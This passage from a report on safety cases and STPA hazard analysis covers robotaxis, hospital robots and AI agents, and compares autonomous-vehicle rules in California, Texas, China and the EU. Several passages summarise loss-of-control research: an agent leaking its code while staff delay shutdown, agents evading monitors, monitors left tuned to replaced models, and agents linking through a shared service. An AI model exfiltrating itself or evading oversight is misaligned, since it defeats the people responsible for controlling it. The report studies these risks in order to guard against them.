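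UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, also relies on a safety case. It lists subjects the case must address but does not prescribe a design or a pass mark for road tests. A company can therefore use any design it can defend, so the outcome depends heavily on who assesses the case.

### Where the model fits in

BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Habli and colleagues put an ethical argument about who benefits from a system and who bears its risks at the top of the safety case. The developer has to show, for instance, that no group bears only risk. For a robotaxi, these groups would include pedestrians who never ride in one. An argument about the system in its setting supports the ethical argument, and arguments about the AI models inside the system support the argument about the system.

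The hospital robot shows why the argument about the model depends on the argument about the deployment. Suppose the hospital claims that the robot stops before it touches anyone standing in its path. The model that detects people then has to recognise them from a distance of at least

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*,

where *v* is the robot's speed, *t* the time it takes to react, *a* its rate of braking and *m* a margin. At 1 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second, braking at 1 m/s² and a margin of half a metre, *d* is 1.5 metres. The developer can test whether the model detects people at that distance, including people in wheelchairs or lying on the floor.

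If the hospital later doubles the speed to 2 m/s so that medicines arrive sooner, *d* rises to 3.5 metres. The model is the same and its test results are still correct, but they no longer support the claim about the deployment. That claim also depends on other arguments, such as one about the brakes. Even perfect detection of people would not have prevented the hold in the doorway.

Habli and colleagues give a similar example, a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. The alert service must locate a fire to within 200 metres, warn the emergency services within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the active fires the satellite's instrument captures. It also must not raise more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. The developers can train the network to miss fewer fires, but the service still can't meet the three-hour limit if the satellite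 passes overhead only twice a day.

STPA can supply the structure for such a safety case. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pattern in which the main claim depends on preventing each loss, and preventing a loss depends on preventing certain hazards. The argument continues down to unsafe commands, their causes and the evidence that safeguards work. When the hospital changes the robot's speed, a reviewer can follow these links to find the claims that need new evidence.

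### Applications to AI in 2025 and 2026

Mylius applied STPA to an AI company's safeguards against an agent that might leak its code. In one scenario he found, staff might notice a leak but delay the shutdown because of pressure to finish research. His analysis identified causes that a published safety case for the same safeguards had not made explicit. But that safety case was only a sketch, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

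*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers prompts to help analysts identify ways people could lose control of an AI system. It applies them to a fictional intelligence agency that uses agents to monitor chats. The prompts cover a simple control loop, not systems with several agents, so they would need extending before anyone could use them to analyse something like the attack on Hugging Face.

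Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used three methods to analyse a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed mainly from public documents:

- STECA, a method for checking an early plan, produced about 50 points on which the plan had to be complete or consistent. For example, the published documents named someone who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could restrict it.
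- STPA showed that an order to stop the agent could come too late, either because a warning was delayed or because the company's procedure was slow.
- FRAM, which studies how ordinary variations in work can combine, showed how safeguards could weaken without any single failure. For example, reviewers who read the agent's explanation along with its code may just confirm that the two match instead of judging the code independently.

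Carlucci and colleagues compared what the three methods found, but they had ruled out FMEA beforehand on theoretical grounds. They did not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA in the Netherlands that included outsiders. The software they analysed applies written rules about welfare benefits, and a caseworker uses its recommendation to decide whether someone is eligible. Eight people took part: four from a city government, two from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. Six of them each annotated a map of the system, and the researchers merged the maps and completed the analysis.

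The analysis produced four loss scenarios. In one, the software uses outdated personal data, and the caseworker trusts its recommendation and wrongly denies someone benefits. In another, the city handles each complaint separately and never notices that the same error has harmed many people. In the other two, an ombudsman and civil society groups can't challenge a decision because they can't get enough information. The city had written in an internal assessment that errors were too marginal to quantify.

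De Troya and colleagues say that the city's public register of algorithms would not have revealed these scenarios by itself, but this claim does not compare the mapping with another method of hazard analysis. No benefit claimants took part, and the ombudsman's staff complained that the maps left out the human story. Similarly, a hospital that mapped its robots with nurses and porters could learn a lot about blocked doorways but miss how a confused patient experiences a robot at night.

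None of these four works had separate teams analyse the same system with STPA and an older method, which would be a fairer test.

### Objections and replies

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards, but they argue that the method makes such judgements open to inspection. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to construct scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. A 2025 standard, SAE J3307, sets out the steps and expected results of an STPA.

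Even with good guidance, a team can get poor results. MIT's *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project that applied STPA to an important information system. The team was skilled and experienced, but after several years the project was not producing the expected results.

A hospital could measure disagreement by having two teams analyse the robot separately. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If its 30 scenarios are also half of all scenarios, there are about 60 in total. The teams have found 50 between them, so about 10 are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because some scenarios are hard for everyone to think of.

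The control diagram can also go out of date. A hospital may convert a storeroom into a ward, or have each assistant look after 30 robots instead of 10. Carlucci and colleagues warn that replacing an AI model can leave a monitor tuned to the old one. Waymo's procedure for dark traffic signals had a similar problem, because it dated from when the fleet was smaller. Habli and colleagues argue that a safety case should change along with the system. That requires someone to notice the change, so the hospital could require a review after every software update and whenever doorway blockages become more frequent.

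Unknown behaviour is a harder problem. STPA helps in one way, because analysts can study the effects of a wrong command without knowing why an AI model would cause the software to give it. For example, they can protect against sudden acceleration with a speed limit that the model can't change. But they can't analyse a connection they don't know exists, such as the one OpenAI's agents made through a shared internal service. STPA might have helped if analysts had drawn that service as a possible link between agents, but its four forms of unsafe control action would not have revealed the link if they had left it out.

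FRAM is also limited by its assumption that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent deliberately evading its monitors would violate this assumption. Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether their framework would work for AI with general human-level abilities, and say there can't be any evidence yet.

A safety case can also become advocacy. Its author usually wants permission to deploy the system, and can choose favourable evidence and describe doubts vaguely. Habli and colleagues cite the review of the 2006 loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, in Afghanistan. The review highlighted how a safety case can become a paper exercise that does little for safety. Greenblatt, one of the researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack, argues that AI developers should focus on collecting evidence instead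 of writing safety cases.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, so the developer can still change the design. That answers the objection to a document written just before launch, but the developer still has an interest in a favourable conclusion. An independent reviewer who can see unfavourable results would help more, particularly one the developer cannot dismiss. The outside reviewers could criticise the unclear terms in Google DeepMind's safety case because the company had put its argument in writing.

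### Evidence that the methods prevent accidents

Leveson and Thomas write that, in all the evaluations they know of, STPA found every cause that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They developed and teach the method, and for details they refer readers to presentations at their own workshops. Finding more causes also doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents, since some may be very unlikely and others may already have good safeguards. Many published STPA analyses in aerospace are incomplete and lack independent validation.

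Mylius cites a pilot of STPA at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects in existing services and judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that STPA can be worth the time it takes, but the estimate is the company's own and was made after the incidents. Connecting a defect to a past incident is easier than picking it out of a long list beforehand.

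Aviation authorities take STPA seriously. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), although the report is not agency policy and one of its authors co-wrote the STPA handbook. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) lists experts from American, European and Brazilian regulators among the project's participants. *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, gives guidance on using STPA. This interest does not establish that airlines or manufacturers that use STPA have fewer accidents.

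There is also little robust evidence that safety cases are an effective way to regulate, a criticism that Habli and colleagues accept even though they support safety cases. They say that industries adopt safety cases because the approach looks sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown that it works. Comparing accident rates before and after adoption would not settle whether safety cases work, because a disaster that leads an industry to adopt them may also lead to better equipment and stricter inspections.

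Hospitals could get better evidence by counting blocked doorways as well as injuries. Suppose a hospital has 20 blockages a month, and changes based on an STPA halve the number. Over two months, it would have about 20 blockages, compared with 40 at a similar hospital without the changes. If the two hospitals had the same underlying rate, a difference that large would occur only about 1% of the time. But if robots injured someone once every ten years in each hospital, researchers would need about 400 hospital-years of data to see 40 injuries without the changes.

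The comparison would need more than two hospitals, because with only two, a difference in results could be due to one having wider corridors. Researchers could randomly assign hospitals to use either STPA or their usual method, with the same budget for improvements. They would also have to check that reducing blocked doorways did not cause more collisions or delay medicines.

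## What laws and public guidance require

In April 2026 California made safety cases compulsory for companies that test or deploy self-driving vehicles on its roads. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the rules the most comprehensive in the country.

A law can require evidence about a component, a machine, one company's fleet, or the combined effect of several companies' machines. Good evidence at one of these levels can be useless at the next. For example, evidence that each car behaves well doesn't show that a fleet is safe if all its cars depend on the same ten remote assistants. California's rules cover the fleet, but none of the regimes compared here requires anyone to assess the combined effect of several operators on a city.

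### What a company must show in California

A company has to test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. The distance for heavy lorries is 500,000 miles at each stage. This testing can reveal frequent faults, but it provides little evidence about crash rates. After 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the 95% upper bound on the injury-crash rate is 60 per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's estimate for human drivers. The company therefore has to rely mainly on its safety case to show that its vehicles are safe.

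California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists what the safety case must cover, and the same list applies to commercial services. The list includes broken parts, functions inadequate for the situation, the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. The company must describe when its cars request remote help, how quickly they get it, the average and longest connection delays, and how it rehearses its response to incidents. The DMV reviews all this and may consult outside experts, but the company chooses and presents the evidence.

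Fleet size gets little attention. A safety case "may include" the expected fleet size, so a company can apparently leave it out. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers commercial services, requires a new application if a company wants to enter new areas, change its operating hours or raise its top speed by more than 15 mph, but not if it wants to put more cars on the same streets. A fleet could grow from 100 cars to 1,000 under the same permit, although a blackout would then produce roughly ten times as many requests for help.

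The DMV can order a company to run fewer cars if problems appear. It normally has to give 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard.

### What a company must report in California

Companies with a commercial permit must report crashes and, every quarter, the miles each car drove. These reports provide some of the data that the insurers' researchers would have needed to calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, but do not break the miles down by street or neighbourhood.

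They must also report every "immobilization", including its time, place and length and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. San Francisco wanted these details after the December blackout. But the DMV defines an immobilization as a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Taken literally, this definition would exclude more than 96% of the 1,593 stops that Waymo counted in the blackout, because those cars eventually drove on by themselves. A car could then block a junction for 50 minutes without being reported. However, the reporting form lets companies record that a remote assistant's command moved the car, so the DMV may intend a broader reading.

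Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks the behaviour as dangerous. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it.

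According to the trucking magazine Land Line, critics complained that the law did not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to report one. The DMV's rules allow it to suspend or restrict a company's permit for any violation of the rules, including failing to report a notice, but they don't specify how many notices should lead to action.

### When a fire crew needs a street cleared

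The same law sets out what a company must do when its cars get in the way of an emergency. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists these provisions as in force since 1 July 2026.

The preparation starts before any fire. If a fire department wants to be able to order driverless cars out of an area, it notifies the company, which has 30 business days to supply the information needed to send and receive such orders. During a fire, the sequence is then:

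1. A dispatcher sends the company a location, such as a junction or a street address, and says how long cars should stay away.
2. Within two minutes, the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
3. If a car is still in the way, firefighters can call the company's emergency line or use a voice link in the car. A person who knows where the cars are and what they are doing must answer within 30 seconds.
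4. That person must be able to hold the car still, move it as the firefighters direct, or let them move it themselves.

Long waits on hold, like those dispatchers had with Waymo during the December blackout, would now break the law. To comply on a similar day, a company would need enough staff to answer several calls at once. The dispatchers' 31 calls averaged about five minutes each, so if six came in together, a company with four people answering would leave two callers waiting for minutes.

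The law sets deadlines for a company to answer the phone and direct its fleet, but not for its cars to move out of the way. Suppose a car receives the order within a minute, but every route out of the area passes an unlit traffic light where it stops to request help. The company has met its deadline, but the car may still be outside the fire station 20 minutes later. The company would still have a reason to avoid this, because the DMV says that cars must leave the area and that it may restrict or suspend a company's permit if they don't.

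All of it also depends on a working connection. California requires companies to use a redundant communications network and to describe what their cars can do if the connection fails, but it does not prescribe what the cars should do in that case.

### Texas and China

EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (June 2026) reported that new state regulations would require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. Like California's rules, they apply to the company that runs the cars as well as to each car. An emergency plan will help more if the company has to rehearse it with the fire and ambulance crews who would rely on it.

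China is drafting a mandatory national standard for self-driving cars. Drafters completed the version for official approval on 16 June 2026, according to the news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). The draft requires the car's own system to respond reasonably if communication becomes unstable or remote assistance fails, and the manufacturer may not leave the problem to remote staff.

Much depends on what counts as a reasonable response. According to the press account of the Wuhan failure, the cars responded by themselves by stopping where they were. A useful test would have to rule out that response, for example by requiring a car with working sensors to leave the traffic lanes before stopping. Even then, testing one car would not show whether the roadside had room for a hundred cars.

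### Factories and public utilities

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from January 2027, covers machines such as factory robots and driverless warehouse trucks. The manufacturer must assess the machine's risks, and an independent body must take part if a safety function depends on machine learning that can change its own behaviour. The regulation covers some interactions between machines, because several machines that work as a single unit under common control count as one machine. It doesn't cover interactions between two companies' robots that meet in the same warehouse aisle. The employer who runs the warehouse has to assess that risk.

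The EU's AI Act will add duties for AI that serves as a safety component in running road traffic, major digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. They concern systems such as software that shuts a valve when gas pressure rises dangerously. The developer can generally carry out the required assessment itself, and must later report serious incidents, within 15 days in most cases but within two days for a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether the two-day deadline applies to a six-hour power cut, which is serious but temporary.

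In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies issued guidance on AI in industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, valves and power stations. It advises operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to prepare for AI failures. Operators have no legal duty to follow it.

A manual fallback requires backup equipment and practised staff as well as a switch. If an AI system sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks, for example, the operator needs a way to disconnect it without stopping the pumps, a conventional controller that keeps the dose within fixed limits, and staff who have recently set the dose by hand. If nobody has done so for two years, the staff may have lost the skill, as Bainbridge warned of process plants in general.

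### What each regime assesses

| Regime | What it assesses | Legal force | Who assesses | Reports after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's robotaxi law and DMV rules | One company's fleet, including its remote staff | Binding, with emergency duties since July 2026 | DMV, using the company's evidence | Crashes, miles, immobilized cars, police notices |
| Texas rules | One company's fleet | State regulations, reported in June 2026 | The state, through licensing | Crashes, under federal rules |
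| China's draft standard | The driving system of a car | Draft awaiting approval in July 2026 | Nobody while it is a draft | None while it is a draft |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A machine, a safety component, or machines controlled as one unit | Binding, from January 2027 | Manufacturer, with an independent body in some cases | Dangers that the manufacturer discovers |
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | An AI component | Binding, from December 2027 | Usually the developer | Serious incidents |
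| Guidance by CISA and partners | AI in one organisation's control systems | Advice | The operator | None |

### Whether to regulate remote assistance

Koopman and Cummings both wanted robotaxi companies to need further permits once their fleets exceed a certain size, Cyprus Mail reported. Koopman also called for proof of earthquake readiness after the San Francisco blackout, and Cummings called for backup remote staff.

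California's rules only partly cover incident response and remote assistance. A company must explain how it rehearses its response to incidents, but the rules don't specify an earthquake scenario or a passing standard. It must also describe how it decides how many remote assistants to have available, but the rules set no minimum and require no further permit for a larger fleet. The 30-second limit applies only to calls from emergency officials. The rules set no time limit for answering a car's own request for help, and those were the requests that piled up in San Francisco.

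Regulators would find it hard to set a minimum now because companies don't disclose the necessary figures. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. He also found that each company set its own limit for how much connection delay is unsafe. Waymo was the only one with assistants overseas, and a substantial share of its assistants had no American driving licence. California requires remote assistants to hold a valid licence but does not specify the issuing country. Markey wants federal regulators to investigate and is preparing legislation.

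Waymo replied that it was already updating its procedure so that cars with information about a power cut could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. This is a reasonable response to a blackout, since a fleet that sends a fifth of the requests for help needs about a fifth of the staff. It would be less adequate in an earthquake, when cars could need help for many reasons at once, such as rubble, closed bridges and crowds in the road.

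A legal minimum number of assistants may not be enough either, since it wouldn't change how companies rank and assign requests. Smith suspects that some companies do this poorly, which could cause even longer delays than a staff shortage. If assistants answer in order of arrival, for instance, they may spend their time on cars that can't move until another car gets out of the way.

The 800-car fleet in the earlier queue calculation had 10 assistants and would have needed 34 to keep up during the power cut. Keeping 24 backup assistants on duty around the clock at $30 an hour each would cost about $6.3 million a year, or $22 per car per day. On an ordinary day, each of the 34 would have about three minutes of work an hour, so the company would need regular drills to keep them alert and in practice. On-call staff would be cheaper but would arrive after the queue had formed.

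If such costs led a company to offer fewer rides, some passengers would drive themselves instead. Teoh and colleagues' figures suggest that Waymo has about 1.2 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, so moving 10 million miles back to human drivers would mean about 12 more. This is a reason to choose rules carefully, but the figures don't justify having no rules, because they leave out ambulances delayed by stalled cars.

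Some companies have welcomed regulation. California's rules lifted a ban on driverless lorries, and Kodiak Robotics, which develops them, said the rules provide clarity while maintaining oversight, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

A regulator could set a performance standard instead of a minimum number of staff. For example, a company might have to show in a drill that no car would block a lane for more than five minutes if half the fleet asked for help at once while the main phone network was down. The company could then decide whether to hire more people, improve its software or run fewer cars. It would have to repeat the drill at the new fleet size as the fleet grew.

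### Several compliant fleets in one city

Companies can each obey the duty to clear an emergency area and still slow one another down. Suppose three companies each have 60 cars near a fire, and all three send them out along the same avenue within two minutes. If the avenue can take 10 of these cars a minute, one fleet would be gone in 6 minutes, but all three would need 18, a delay that a drill with one company would not reveal.

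Backups can have the same weakness. Each company may satisfy the requirement for redundant communications by using two mobile networks. If all three companies use the same two, an earthquake that brings both down would cut off every robotaxi in the city. The companies might also rely on the same towing firm to retrieve their cars.

California's reports would only partly reveal such problems. Each company has to state whether an immobilization involved several stuck vehicles "of the same manufacturer" within 50 metres of each other. If one company's car blocks another's, neither has to mention it. The DMV could still find many of these cases by comparing the companies' reports, because commercial fleets must give the time of each immobilization and a location precise to about 11 metres.

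Finding such conflicts in advance would take planning that includes all the operators. Smith and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, and cities that depend on automated vehicles. They want developers, regulators and especially local officials to take part. Smith describes local officials as often among the best informed and least empowered people in the field. California's DMV, by contrast, already has legal authority to make rules about the total number of automated vehicles deployed on public roads, but its new deployment rules don't limit that number.
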